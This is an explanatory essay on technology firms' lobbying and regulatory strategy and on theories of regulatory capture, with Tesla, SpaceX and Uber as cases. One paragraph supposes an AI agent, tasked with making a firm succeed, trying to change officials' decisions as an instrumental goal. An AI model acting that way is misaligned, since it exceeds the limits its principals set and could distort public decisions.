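# Lobbying and regulatory strategy in the success of technology firms, and what they imply for AI agents

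## What is political work for a technology firm, and when does a firm need it?

Political work is any effort by a technology firm or its agents to change what officials, lawmakers or voters decide. It can be as small as a meeting with a legislator's staff or as large as a statewide ballot campaign. Lobbying, the best-known kind, is direct communication with officials or lawmakers, usually paid, that aims to influence their decisions. All of this is part of a firm's regulatory strategy, which is its plan for dealing with rules. A regulatory strategy doesn't have to include political work, and many firms simply obey the rules.

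Firms do political work because a product can function well and still be impossible to sell. A company cannot lawfully launch a rocket from the United States without a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration, and the satellites on board cannot transmit without the right to use a band of radio spectrum. SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company, described this dependence to investors in the prospectus for its 2026 share sale. Moneywise (2026) identified launch licences, spectrum authorisations and export controls as things that could each stall the company's operations, and Via Satellite's *SpaceX's IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company's Financials* (2026) also listed regulatory delay among the risks.

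In the United States, a carmaker certifies for itself that a vehicle meets federal safety standards and may then sell it, according to Tesla's annual report for 2025 (Tesla, 2026). Driverless cars face more obstacles because some of those standards don't account for vehicles designed to drive themselves, and states and cities add their own restrictions. In Europe, according to the same report, some design requirements can prevent the use of self-driving systems entirely.

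Officials also matter as customers. The government is the only buyer of military satellite launches, so a firm with a cheaper rocket earns nothing from them until procurement officers open the contract to bids. Firms can also depend on decisions that the public seldom notices, such as a technical standard that determines whether one firm's charger fits another firm's car, or a liability rule that determines whether the owner or the manufacturer pays when a driverless car hits someone. Some income exists only because of a rule. Tesla, for example, earns tradable credits under emissions regulations and sells them to companies that need them to comply. In July 2025 Congress repealed the tax credits for people who buy electric cars, and Tesla reports that the same law also restricted some of the tradable credit programmes.

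The Stanford economist David Baron gave this side of business its usual name, nonmarket strategy. In *The Nonmarket Strategy System*, Baron (1995) separated a firm's market environment from its nonmarket environment, the social, political and legal arrangements that structure its dealings with governments, activists and the public. A nonmarket strategy is a plan for dealing with the nonmarket environment. Baron wanted managers to draw it up together with their competitive plans, since nonmarket forces can shut a firm out of a market or let it in, and can handicap its rivals. *A Review of the Nonmarket Strategy Literature* (Mellahi et al., 2016) still built on his idea, which it described as "managing the institutional or societal context of economic competition". The term covers more than political engagement, since a firm that holds down its prices so that activists will leave it alone has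 a nonmarket strategy even if it never speaks to an official.

### Four responses to a rule

A firm that runs into a rule can comply with it, design around it, ask for permission, or try to change it. Tesla has done all four, and most of its efforts to design around rules, get permission, or change them have involved one type of law.

Every American state has statutes on relations between carmakers and their dealers. Crane (2016), in *Tesla, Dealer Franchise Laws, and the Politics of Crony Capitalism*, traces them to lobbying by dealers between the 1930s and the 1950s, when Ford, General Motors and Chrysler dominated the market and could press a small local dealership to take cars it had no hope of selling. Many of the statutes also forbid manufacturers to sell directly to the public, so that they cannot undercut their own dealers. Tesla had no dealers and did not want any. Musk argued that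 a dealer that made its money from petrol cars could not explain the advantages of electric ones without disparaging the rest of its stock. *Consumer Reports* found some support for this when it sent secret shoppers to 85 dealerships that stocked electric cars, and staff at 35 of them recommended a petrol car instead.

Tesla complies with crash safety rules by certifying its cars, as other carmakers do, but it has often worked around dealer laws. In states that refuse it a dealer's licence, Tesla generally conducts the sale out of state, and in some of them it runs "galleries" where visitors can look at a car but not buy one. Crane reports that gallery staff in Texas could not quote a price. In 2021 Tesla opened a shop on the land of Nambé Pueblo, north of Santa Fe. New Mexico bans the company's direct sales, but Attanasio (2021), in *Tesla tries new trick to get around state car dealership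 laws*, explains that state law does not apply on tribal land. Elsewhere Tesla asked for permission, as in Virginia, where the motor vehicle department let it apply for a single dealership licence. In many states it has also tried to change the law, or to stop dealers from changing it first.

These responses affect others differently. A firm that complies or gets a licence leaves the rule as it was. So does a firm that finds a gap, but it gives the rule's defenders a reason to close the gap. A firm that wins a new rule may change the rules for its whole industry or only for itself, depending on the drafting. Washington State's 2014 compromise let a manufacturer sell direct if it had held a dealer's licence on 1 January of that year and had no franchised dealers. Tesla qualified, but later entrants could not sell direct unless they struck a bargain of their own. The compromise therefore protected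 Tesla from new competitors in direct sales, although Tesla had campaigned against a protected market.

The line between complying with a rule and changing it is also unclear, because somebody has to decide what the rule means. Michigan's statute required manufacturers to sell only through "its" franchised dealers, and Tesla, which had no dealers, could plausibly argue that the statute didn't apply to it. In October 2014 a state senator amended a pending bill on titling fees to delete "its" from the statute, which ended Tesla's argument once the bill became law. The bill passed with one vote against, and Crane found that few of the legislators who supported it had understood that it was aimed at Tesla.

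### How firms try to change a rule

Much of the work is supplying information. Legislators and their staff cover more subjects than they can master, so a firm can help them by bringing figures, a draft or a demonstration. When car dealers in North Carolina proposed a law against direct sales, Tesla took the governor and the Speaker of the House for test drives. The proposal failed, and a popular guess is that the test drives were the reason. Firms also hire former officials, who know how an agency makes decisions and can get its staff to return their calls.

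Besides lobbying, firms can donate to candidates. The Michigan senator who moved the amendment had reportedly received campaign contributions from car dealers. Firms can also share the cost of lobbying through trade associations. In 1917, for example, thirty Chicago car dealers went to Congress to argue that cars were not luxuries. They won a 40% cut in the luxury tax and went on to found the national association that still lobbies for dealers (Lau 2025, *Dormant No More*).

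When officials will not act, a firm can sue or appeal to the public. Uber and Airbnb became known for recruiting their users to campaign for them. The prospect of a public vote can be enough to change the law. In 2026, after private talks between manufacturers and dealers, Washington State widened its exception for direct sales to cover some other makers of electric cars. Sidley's *Washington State Allows Direct Sales of Electric Vehicles* attributes the deal at least partly to the dealers' wish to avoid a ballot initiative that might have gone much further. The change was still narrow, since a manufacturer qualifies only if it makes nothing but electric vehicles, has never signed a franchise agreement, and had 300 of its cars registered in the state before 2026.

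Lobbying differs from compliance and from bribery, though critics often conflate it with the latter. A bribe gives an official something of value in exchange for an official act, whereas a firm pays its lobbyist to give officials arguments and information. Political donations come closest to bribery. American law permits them within limits if the donor and candidate do not agree on an exchange, but a sceptic can fairly wonder how much an unspoken understanding differs from a spoken one. A firm is doing compliance work when it tries to show officials that it meets an existing rule, for example in a licence application. It is lobbying, in the ordinary sense, when it asks them to interpret the rule differently or write a new one, though statutes that regulate lobbyists define lobbying more narrowly. A firm may do both with the same officials, even in the same meeting.

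### Firms that needed officials to move, and firms that did not

SpaceX's dispute with the US Air Force shows several of these tools in use within a year. In December 2013 the Air Force signed a contract for 36 rocket cores, the main bodies of launch vehicles, with United Launch Alliance (ULA), a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin. The Air Force invited no other bids. At the time, SpaceX was weeks away from the last flight it needed to qualify for such work.

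Musk went to Congress before SpaceX sued on 28 April 2014. Testifying to a Senate subcommittee on 5 March, he thanked its members for supporting competition in the launch programme and backing new entrants (Musk, 2014, *Statement of Elon Musk*). SpaceX's *Complaint* (2014) put the Air Force's budget for a ULA launch at $400 million and the price of an equivalent SpaceX launch at around $100 million, figures the company presented to support its own case. SpaceX said it sought "merely the opportunity to compete". The lawsuit was a gamble, and Fortune (2015) called it a rare case of a company suing the organisation that would be its biggest customer if it won.

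While the suit was pending, in December 2014, Congress told the Defense Department to put more launches out to bid and restricted new contracts for launches on Russian engines, which powered ULA's Atlas V rocket. ULA then tried to have the suit dismissed, arguing that Congress had in effect ratified the existing contract. The judge refused in January 2015, holding that the new law did not excuse the Air Force from the ordinary rules of procurement (Braden 2015, *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. v. USA*). SpaceX settled later that month and dropped its claims. According to the company, the Air Force agreed to work with it on certification and opened more launches to competition (SpacePolicyOnline 2015, *SpaceX Drops Lawsuit Against Air Force*). The Air Force certified SpaceX in May.

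The contracts took longer to win. In 2020 SpaceX won 40% of up to 34 military launches, and ULA won the rest. *Losers and (sore) winners* (Foust, 2020) says that even after that award, SpaceX continued a second lawsuit over development money it had not received. By April 2025 SpaceX had overtaken ULA. *SpaceX, ULA, Blue Origin clinch $13.5 billion-dollar Pentagon launch contracts* (Roulette and Taylor) reports that SpaceX won 28 missions worth $5.9 billion, out of roughly 54, while the U.S. Space Force expected ULA to get 19.

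It is hard to say how much of this the lawsuit achieved. A senior Pentagon official had already ordered the Air Force to bring back competition in 2012, and Russia's annexation of Crimea in early 2014, not anything SpaceX did, made ULA's engines a political liability. SpaceX also had a working rocket, without which no court could have won it launches. Politics probably affected the timing. SpaceX warned in its complaint that the contract would keep it out of much of the market until fiscal year 2020 or later, and the settlement brought some of that business forward.

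Tesla's case is weaker evidence that technology firms need political work than it first appears. Crane judged in 2016 that winning the right to sell directly to customers had been a greater obstacle for Tesla than batteries or charging stations. He is well informed but not neutral, since he testified and wrote on Tesla's behalf, according to Michigan Law, his own school. Dealers also kept some of their protections. Lau sorts the states into five groups, from those that let any manufacturer sell directly to those that let none, with one group that makes an exception only for Tesla. Yet Tesla built nearly two million cars in 2023 with many of the restrictions still in force, and buyers could order online or cross a state line. SpaceX had no similar workaround, because the US government is the only buyer of launches for American military satellites.

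A firm can also lose its political gains. In 2025 a New York legislator who had once supported Tesla proposed to end its exemption from the state's franchise law and pass the benefit to rival brands. She told Fortune (2025) that she was "making amends" for having been wrong about Musk.

Most consumer products never meet an obstacle of this kind. As Lau points out, Dell sold computers directly to the public and Apple sells phones in its own shops, and no dealers' statute stopped them. A developer could release a spreadsheet program in the 1980s, or a photo-sharing site twenty years later, without a licence or a safety test, and its success then depended on customers. Software firms relied on law, especially copyright, but seldom had to get it changed before they could start. Regulators looked into the largest firms over competition and privacy after their products had succeeded. A firm's early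 need for politics therefore depends on whether someone other than the customer can block the sale, and on how hard it is to get around them.

The same question arises when an AI agent runs the venture. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as email, payments and code. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a high score. Suppose an owner tells an agent to make a rocket company succeed and judges it on the result. If success depends on an official's decision, the agent could try to change that decision, just as it could try to change the price or the engine. A favourable ruling would then be an instrumental goal, which is a goal pursued because it helps to reach another. An agent in charge of a spreadsheet program might never have reason to seek such a ruling.

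## When and why does regulation come to serve the firms it governs?

States first passed dealer laws to protect small dealerships from Ford and General Motors, but decades later the laws were keeping out a carmaker that had no dealers. This looks like regulatory capture, in which an industry works to steer regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. But car buyers have far more votes than car dealers, so it isn't obvious why a democracy should side with the dealers. Political scientists and economists have proposed several explanations since the 1950s, and each leads to different expectations about when an industry will get its way.

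### Ageing agencies and small groups

The political scientist Marver Bernstein gave one of the earliest general accounts in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). He thought that regulatory agencies pass through a life cycle. During gestation, a long campaign against some abuse builds enough public anger for the legislature to act. The young agency is zealous but inexperienced, and it faces an industry that has better lawyers and contests everything. By maturity, the public has lost interest but the industry still deals with the agency every day, and the staff come to value smooth relations and settled procedure. In old age, the agency mostly protects the firms it oversees, until a new scandal restarts the cycle.

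An 1892 letter helped inspire this life-cycle picture. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. He wrote that as the new railway commission got older, it would be more inclined to take "the business and railroad view of things". *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) points out that the letter records what one interested lawyer expected, not what the commission did. The life cycle is also puzzling because an industry strong enough to take over an agency should often have been strong enough to stop the legislature from creating it.

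The economist Mancur Olson explained the industry's staying power in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that large groups usually fail to form, because each member benefits from a successful campaign whether or not they paid for it. An earlier view, which *Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America* (Walker, 1983) traces to David Truman, was that people who share a grievance form a group more or less spontaneously.

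Suppose a rule is worth $100 million to one firm and costs 200 million people $1 each. The public loses twice what the firm gains, and informed voters would overwhelmingly reject the rule. But the firm would spend millions to keep it, while a citizen would have little reason to spend an afternoon reading about it to save a dollar. Organising those citizens is also hard. A $2 million campaign against the rule would need only a cent from each person, but collecting each cent would cost more than a cent, and someone who gave $20 instead would save only $1 if the campaign won. Economists call this pattern concentrated benefits and diffuse costs.

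An industry with enough members has the same trouble. If the $100 million went to 10,000 small firms, each would get $10,000, and none would pay for a $1 million campaign alone, though all would be better off if somebody did. Olson thought large groups organise mainly when they can sell their members something else, such as cheap insurance, and lobby with the proceeds. He may have underrated other sources of money. American consumer and environmental groups multiplied in the 1960s and 1970s, often with funds from foundations and rich donors.

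### Regulation as something an industry buys

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler treated regulation as a good that industries demand and politicians supply. He argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though most people now associate the idea with Stigler.

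Stigler used oil import quotas to explain why an industry might prefer regulation to cash. The quotas cost American consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, and he reckoned that the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. But a cash subsidy attracts newcomers, who then share it, whereas a quota can be limited to existing refiners. He therefore expected an industry with political power to try to control entry, which protects its rent, meaning income above what a firm would earn under open competition. He also expected industries to seek direct subsidies, curbs on substitutes (butter producers would like to suppress margarine), and official price-fixing, which stops members from undercutting one another.

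Politicians supply these favours because they need votes and money. Voters choose between candidates every few years on many issues at once, and most never learn how their representative voted on oil quotas, but the oil industry does. Stigler argued that if a representative turns down ten large industries, they will all work to elect someone more accommodating. The representative cannot make up the loss by winning over everyone who dislikes oil quotas, farm subsidies and unnecessary navy yards, because few of those people are paying attention. Stigler therefore had no patience with economists who denounced the Interstate Commerce Commission for favouring the railways. He compared them to people who criticise a grocery chain for selling groceries, and said that reformers would have to change the commission's political support instead of preaching to its members.

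He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), which licensed American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938. The number of federally licensed trucking firms operating fell from 20,788 in 1945 to 16,836 in 1955, although the freight they hauled grew immensely and thousands applied for new certificates.

His statistical tests were less impressive. He compared the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s and found, as he had predicted, that limits were higher where many farmers owned trucks, where railways made longer hauls and so competed less with trucks, and where the roads were good. These factors accounted for half of the variation between states for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. He also used the size of occupations and their concentration in cities to predict when states would license eleven of them,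 from barbers to veterinarians. Only nine of his 22 estimates were statistically significant, though all nine were in the direction he predicted, and he conceded that the results were "not robust". Three years later, Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, called the economists' version of capture theory the most promising one available but found significant weaknesses in both the theory and the research behind it.

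### Why an industry seldom gets everything

In Stigler's theory, interest groups bid for regulation and one group wins. His Chicago colleague Sam Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, asked what a politician would do if he also worried about the losers' votes. Peltzman concluded that regulators will generally not serve a single economic interest, and reported that Stigler had reached the same view.

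A small example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that at a price of p, buyers want q = 100 − p units of some product, and that each unit costs 20 to make. The industry's profit is (p − 20)(100 − p). Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, is (100 − p)²/2. The regulator picks the price that maximises

(p − 20)(100 − p) + β(100 − p)²/2

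where β is the weight on a dollar for consumers relative to a dollar for producers. Setting the derivative with respect to p equal to zero gives 120 − 2p − β(100 − p) = 0, so

p = (120 − 100β)/(2 − β).

| Weight on consumers (β) | Price | Quantity sold | Profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 800 |
| 0.5 | about 46.7 | about 53.3 | about 1,422 | about 1,422 |
| 1 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 3,200 |

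If β is 0, the regulator gives consumers no weight and sets the monopoly price, as the manager of a cartel would. If β is 1, it weighs consumers and producers equally, and the price falls to cost. For values in between, the price lies between these two levels. Even a little consumer influence moves the price below the monopoly level, because a small cut from that level barely reduces profit. A cut from 60 to 59 costs the industry 1 in profit and gives buyers 40.5, so a regulator who gave consumers a thirtieth of the industry's weight would still make it. Peltzman's main correction to Stigler is therefore that a government-run cartel will yield its members less than a perfect private cartel would.

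We can't use the example to work out where real prices settle, because nobody observes β. It also simplifies Peltzman's model, in which the regulator seeks votes and each extra dollar for one side adds less support than the last, so the weights change with the price.

The same reasoning suggests which industries politicians will want to regulate. For the regulator with β = 0.5, moving a competitive industry from a price of 20 to the preferred 46.7 raises the regulator's score by 533, and bringing a monopoly down from 60 raises it by 133. Regulating an industry that already charges 45 raises it by only 2. Peltzman thought this might explain why American governments regulated natural monopolies such as railways and telephones, and also highly competitive trades such as trucking, taxis and barbering, but were slower to regulate industries in between. He admitted that this didn't explain why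 governments left so many competitive shops and manufacturers alone.

In a 1983 article, Gary Becker, another Chicago economist, shifted attention from the politician to the interest groups. In his model, those who gain from a policy and those who lose from it both spend resources on political pressure, and the outcome depends on the relative pressure each side exerts. Most transfers destroy some value, so the losers lose more than the winners gain. In the pricing example, raising the price from 20 to 21 gives producers 79 and costs consumers 79.5, so little is lost, but raising it from 59 to 60 gives producers only 1 and costs consumers 40.5. As a favour grows, its beneficiaries have less to gain from the next increase and its victims have more reason to resist. Becker therefore expected competition between groups to restrain the most wasteful policies and to help policies that correct market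 failures.

Becker's conclusion is more optimistic than Stigler's, but it depends on whether the victims can organise. The 200 million people losing a dollar each together lose twice what the firm gains, yet they may still exert no pressure. Groups also may not respond to one another as Becker supposed. Ando, in *Do interest groups compete?*, studied pressure over which species the US government should add to its endangered list. Groups did respond to costs and benefits, but her results did not support the hypothesis that they adjust their pressure strategically in response to their opponents'.

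### Regulators who depend on the industry

In all these models the regulator knows what the industry's favours are worth, but real regulators often have to ask the industry. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, 1991) bases a theory of capture on this gap in knowledge.

In another example, again with invented numbers, Congress wants a firm to provide a service and believes it will cost $100 million. Congress employs an agency to check, and the agency discovers that the firm can do it for $80 million. Congress will pay $80 million if the agency reports this, but $100 million if it doesn't, and the firm would keep the extra $20 million. The firm would therefore offer the agency's staff up to $20 million for their silence, perhaps as well-paid jobs later. The staff wouldn't have to report a false figure, since they could say their inquiry was inconclusive.

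Congress can respond by reducing what the firm gains from silence. If it lets the firm keep only half of any saving, silence is worth $10 million instead of $20 million. If it reimburses the firm's costs, silence is worth nothing. But a firm that keeps less of its savings has less reason to cut costs, so guarding against capture makes the service more expensive, and the public pays the extra even where the agency's staff are honest.

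An earlier version of *The politics of government decision-making* also rejected Stigler's idea that regulation goes to whichever group will pay most for it. An agency can withhold evidence to help a group that gains from concealment, but it cannot manufacture evidence to help a group that would gain from disclosure. Industries that regulators understand poorly should therefore be the most successful at influencing them.

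A regulator can depend on an industry's information even when no one has been paid to stay silent. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner uses the term "information capture" for cases where interest groups exploit an agency's duty to consider every submission by burying the agency in complex material. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, links this to the broader idea of cultural capture, in which regulators come to see the world as the industry does. He describes three ways this can happen: regulators are more willing to accept a position from people they regard as their own kind, people of higher status, and people in their social circle.

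Kwak's evidence comes partly from experiments. In one, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own randomly assigned platoon more than they trusted others. In another, people offered more money to players who wore the label "star", which was in effect assigned at random. He then looks for the same tendencies in banking. Between 2009 and the middle of 2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists, so regulators and lobbyists were often the same people at different stages of their careers. When staff setting up the new consumer finance bureau visited a large bank in 2010, an official from the bank's usual regulator said "No, I'm one of you" to a bank executive who had mistaken the official for one of the bureau's staff.

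This is suggestive, but a platoon game is very different from a decision on bank capital. Kwak accepts that in most cases it will be impossible to prove that cultural capture determined the outcome. There were respectable arguments for bank deregulation, and an official could have found them convincing without ever socialising with bankers. Relying on the industry can also be sensible. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, report Nolan McCarty's finding that, where policy is complex, regulators who sincerely pursue the public interest may still make decisions that seem to favour industry, because they need information that only firms have. Banning the activity or leaving it unregulated might be worse than relying on firms in this way.

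### Why firms ask for rules

Firms often complain about regulation, but they also ask for it, partly because a rule can raise a rival's costs by more than their own. Suppose a safety test costs every firm $10 million a year. A firm selling 100 million units pays 10 cents a unit, and a firm selling one million pays $10. If small firms leave the market and the price rises by 50 cents, the large firm comes out $40 million a year ahead. A firm of any size can gain similarly if it has a cleaner factory or a patent on the approved equipment. *Lobbying for Regulations: When Big Business Says Yes*, a recent working paper from the research network CESifo, cites Sharon Oster's 1982 article on how parts of an industry use regulation strategically.

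Firms that want protection from competition find it hard to defend in public, so it helps to have an ally with a better argument. The economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983, after laws that close liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers benefit because their legal competitors are shut for the day. The two groups needn't meet. The Baptists give politicians a reason they can state in public, while the bootleggers can quietly supply money. American air pollution policy had a similar coalition in 1977, when Congress in effect required new coal-fired power stations to install equipment that removes sulphur, even if they burned low-sulphur coal from the West. Environmental groups wanted cleaner air, and eastern mining interests wanted power stations to keep buying high-sulphur coal.

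A rule can burden small firms more than large ones even if no firm lobbied for it to gain an advantage. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two of Peltzman's later examples, the American requirement that companies prove new drugs safe and effective, and the bank rules that followed the 2008 crisis. Large firms can absorb the costs of both more easily than small ones, and many small banks left the market. This harms competition, but the rules may still be worth having, and we can't infer from the harm who asked for them.

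Scholars have sometimes skipped that step. Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas found in 1987 that workplace safety and environmental rules fell harder on small firms and on industries in the American South, and concluded that regulation was a "predatory device". W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile companies stopped asking for changes to the limits on cotton dust once they had complied, and presumed that they liked the barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss object that the rule might have survived because American institutions make any law hard to change, or because the public supported it. A similar problem arises in the law review article *Law Proofing the Future*, where Dickinson (2026) applies Stigler and Olson to technology law and expects companies like Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to restrain them. Critics now make the same accusation against AI companies. The expectation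 is reasonable, but showing that it is correct takes evidence about particular rules.

### Putting the theory to the test

Stigler's best example soon became hard for his theory to explain. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, and the CAB closed a few years later. In 1980 Congress opened up trucking. Most established airlines had opposed airline deregulation, with United the main exception, and trucking companies and the Teamsters, their drivers' union, had opposed trucking deregulation. These compact, well-funded groups lost to the diffuse interests of passengers and shippers, even though they had large rents to defend.

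Their opposition supports half of Stigler's account, since firms don't usually fight to keep rules that hurt them, but their defeat contradicts his prediction about who wins. Economists had shown that fares were much lower on routes inside California and Texas, where the CAB had no authority. Senator Edward Kennedy publicised the comparison at hearings in 1975, and inflation gave politicians a reason to care about prices. Alfred Kahn, the economist whom President Carter put in charge of the CAB, began loosening its rules before Congress acted.

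Peltzman later defended the theory by arguing that regulation had used up much of the rent it created. Airlines that could not compete on fares competed on frequent flights and better meals until their costs rose to match their prices, which left them less rent to defend. This argument fits airlines better than trucking, where licences were still valuable assets just before reform and companies had to write them off afterwards.

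The political scientist James Q. Wilson offered a different explanation of such cases in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), a collection of studies of American agencies. He agreed that concentrated interests organise more easily but denied that every policy pits a concentrated winner against diffuse losers. In his view, the outcome depends on how widely both the benefits and the costs are spread.

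| Benefits | Costs | Wilson's name for the politics | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | Diffuse | Client | Airline licensing under the 1938 law |
| Concentrated | Concentrated | Interest-group | Workplace safety, with unions facing employers |
| Diffuse | Concentrated | Entrepreneurial | Car safety and pollution laws of the 1960s and 1970s |
| Diffuse | Diffuse | Majoritarian | The Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 |

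Stigler's account explains client politics well but car safety less well, because there Congress imposed costs on a few powerful manufacturers for the benefit of everyone who travels by road. Wilson explained that a political entrepreneur can act on behalf of people who will never organise themselves. Ralph Nader did so for drivers, and the 1966 scandal over General Motors hiring private detectives to investigate him helped his cause. Wilson also thought that many officials cared about their professional reputation or their career inside the agency, neither of which an industry controls. His categories are easier to apply afterwards than in advance, as with airline regulation, which looked like client politics until Kennedy and Kahn took it up as political entrepreneurs.

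Carpenter and Moss argue that showing an industry had a motive to seek a policy, or benefited from it, isn't enough to prove capture. Stigler had told researchers that a policy's "truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". But every regulation moves money from someone to someone else, as the economist Roger Noll warned, so a researcher who looks for a winner will always find one. Carpenter and Moss would require anyone alleging capture to give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, demonstrate that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and produce evidence that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

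Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Suppose a rule brings the public benefits worth 10 at a cost of 4. If industry influence destroys 2 of the net benefit, the public is still ahead by 4. This is weak capture, and the sensible response is to reduce the influence. If influence destroys 7, the public would be better off without the rule. This is strong capture, and it makes sense to repeal or replace the rule. Stigler's followers often went straight from evidence of influence to a case for deregulation, without asking whether the public was still better off with the rule. Capture can also lead to deregulation. Carpenter and Moss call it corrosive capture when firms weaken rules or their enforcement against the public interest, and they think this is now more common than the entry barriers that worried Stigler.

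By their standard, the evidence of capture in several famous cases looks weaker. They regard the CAB as probably the closest to a demonstrated example in the United States, but say that proof of the airlines' intent and action "remains elusive". In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies for broadcasting, and later scholars blamed existing stations that wanted to keep out competitors. Moss and Carpenter report that the record, examined more closely, shows no sign of improper pressure from those stations, and that listeners and radio manufacturers also supported the decision. They suspect that strong capture is rare but that some weak capture affects most regulation.

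Their test may be too strict. Firms seldom write down that they intend to harm the public, and the authors accept that the test may miss real cases. It also excludes most cultural capture, unless someone can show that the industry set out to change how officials think.

As late as 2006, Ernesto Dal Bó wrote in a review of the field that "empirical evidence on the causes and consequences of regulatory capture is scarce". His review still found questions that researchers could study without knowing anyone's motives. One was whether the way a state chooses its regulators affects what they do. Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate had found that electricity prices tended to be lower in American states that elected their utility regulators than in states where politicians appointed them. This fits the idea that a separate election makes consumers harder to ignore, though states that elect regulators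 may differ in other ways. Another was the effect of the revolving door between agencies and industry, which may make officials lenient but may also bring in people who understand the business. Economists have since done more to measure what firms gain from their spending on lobbying.

The public interest remains the hardest part to define. In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggested measuring it by the statutes that legislatures have passed and courts have upheld. That works when an agency ignores its statute, but not when an industry gets the statute it wants. By this measure, a Michigan official who enforced the 2014 dealer amendment against Tesla would have been serving the public interest.

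## How did Uber, Airbnb and others make changing the law part of their business?

Capture theory is mostly about firms that already have a market and want rules to protect it. Uber was a newcomer to a market where such rules protected existing firms. Many American cities let a car work as a taxi only if it had a special licence, often called a medallion, and they issued very few. New York's stock of medallions grew from about 12,000 to about 13,000 in seventy-five years. Uber went ahead despite the risk and set out to get the rules changed.

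The American law professors Barry and Pollman (2016) named this practice in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*. They use the term only for companies that choose a line of business intending to get its rules changed, and for which that effort is "a significant part of the business plan". Tesla fits because its founders decided early on to sell directly to buyers, knowing that many states prohibited it. Most firms that lobby don't fit the definition. American carmakers have long fought fuel-economy rules, but they weren't founded on a plan to change the law. Banks spent years working to weaken the limits on where they could open branches, but their business was legal and profitable throughout.

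The definition applies to a line of business, not a whole company. Google's search engine was plainly legal, while its self-driving cars could not become a business until states allowed them on their roads. The definition also covers changes made without a vote in a legislature, because an agency's credible promise not to enforce a law can help a company just as much. Barry and Pollman admit that the boundary is a matter of degree, and they treat the delivery company Federal Express as a borderline case. It started in 1971 with no plan to change any law, found that it could not prosper under the federal rules on air cargo, began lobbying hard in 1976 and won deregulation a year later.

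### Start, grow, then call on the users

Regulatory entrepreneurs hire lobbyists and former officials, as other companies do. Barry and Pollman found that the newer ones also used three less familiar tactics, usually in sequence.

A company begins by operating without permission in what it calls a legal grey area. This is easier with new technology, because the company can argue that legislators who wrote the law before smartphones existed cannot have meant it to cover apps. Uber and Lyft, its main American rival, said that they were not taxi companies and only connected passengers with independent drivers. Barry and Pollman think that a motivated company can often manufacture a grey area, and that its main concern is not whether its reading of the law is correct. Uber reportedly ignored an order to stop operating in San Francisco, its first city.

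The company then tries to become "too big to ban" before officials can respond. Uber once cut fares by a quarter in Los Angeles and San Francisco but kept paying drivers as if passengers had paid full price. It normally kept 20% of each fare, so on a $20 ride the driver would still have received $16 while the passenger paid only $15, and Uber would have lost a dollar. This makes little sense as ordinary pricing, but it brought in new riders who might complain if a city tried to take the service away.

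When officials act against Uber, the company calls on its users. In 2014 Virginia's motor vehicle department ordered Uber to stop operating. Uber sent its riders in the state the contact details of the official involved, and hundreds wrote to him within days. It also hired a team of lobbyists. Within 48 hours the state's transport secretary had told the department to leave Uber's drivers alone, and Uber received a temporary permit some weeks later. In Illinois, Uber's petition against a bill drew 25,000 signatures in its first hour, and the governor vetoed the bill.

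An app removes much of the difficulty that Mancur Olson saw in organising large groups. Uber could write to every rider in a state at almost no cost, and a rider could answer in perhaps a minute. Barry and Pollman therefore see regulatory entrepreneurs as a possible counterweight to industries that profit from obscure rules. But the company chooses which causes its users hear about, and it picks the profitable ones. Barry and Pollman liken these firms to bootleggers who create their own Baptists, after Bruce Yandle's account of how bootleggers profit from alcohol restrictions that Baptists support on moral grounds.

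The method suits some products much better than others. The company must be able to add users quickly, which is possible for software but not for an advertising agency. It needs frequent contact with its users, and it helps to know where they live so that their messages reach their own representatives. Affluent users help because American policy tends to follow the preferences of people with high incomes, and working-class users help because their stories win sympathy. Uber had affluent riders and working-class drivers. Tesla had more trouble finding sympathetic users because its cheapest car cost about $70,000 for a long time.

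The law matters as much as the product. A company can treat a modest fine as a running cost, but in some states transferring money without a licence is a crime punishable by prison, so payment start-ups have been more careful. City and state rules are also easier to change than national ones, because a company can start where its prospects are best and its money goes further. Two months before New York's 2013 election, all the candidates for mayor together had spent about $30 million, whereas Barack Obama and Mitt Romney each spent roughly $1 billion on the 2012 presidential race.

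Popularity with users helps a company least in court. Napster, which let people share music files, and Aereo, which streamed broadcast television over the internet, both had keen users. Private plaintiffs sued both companies in federal court under national copyright law, and both went bankrupt. The makers of video recorders won a similar fight in the Supreme Court in 1984, but they had to persuade judges to do so.

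### Uber's victories and how long they lasted

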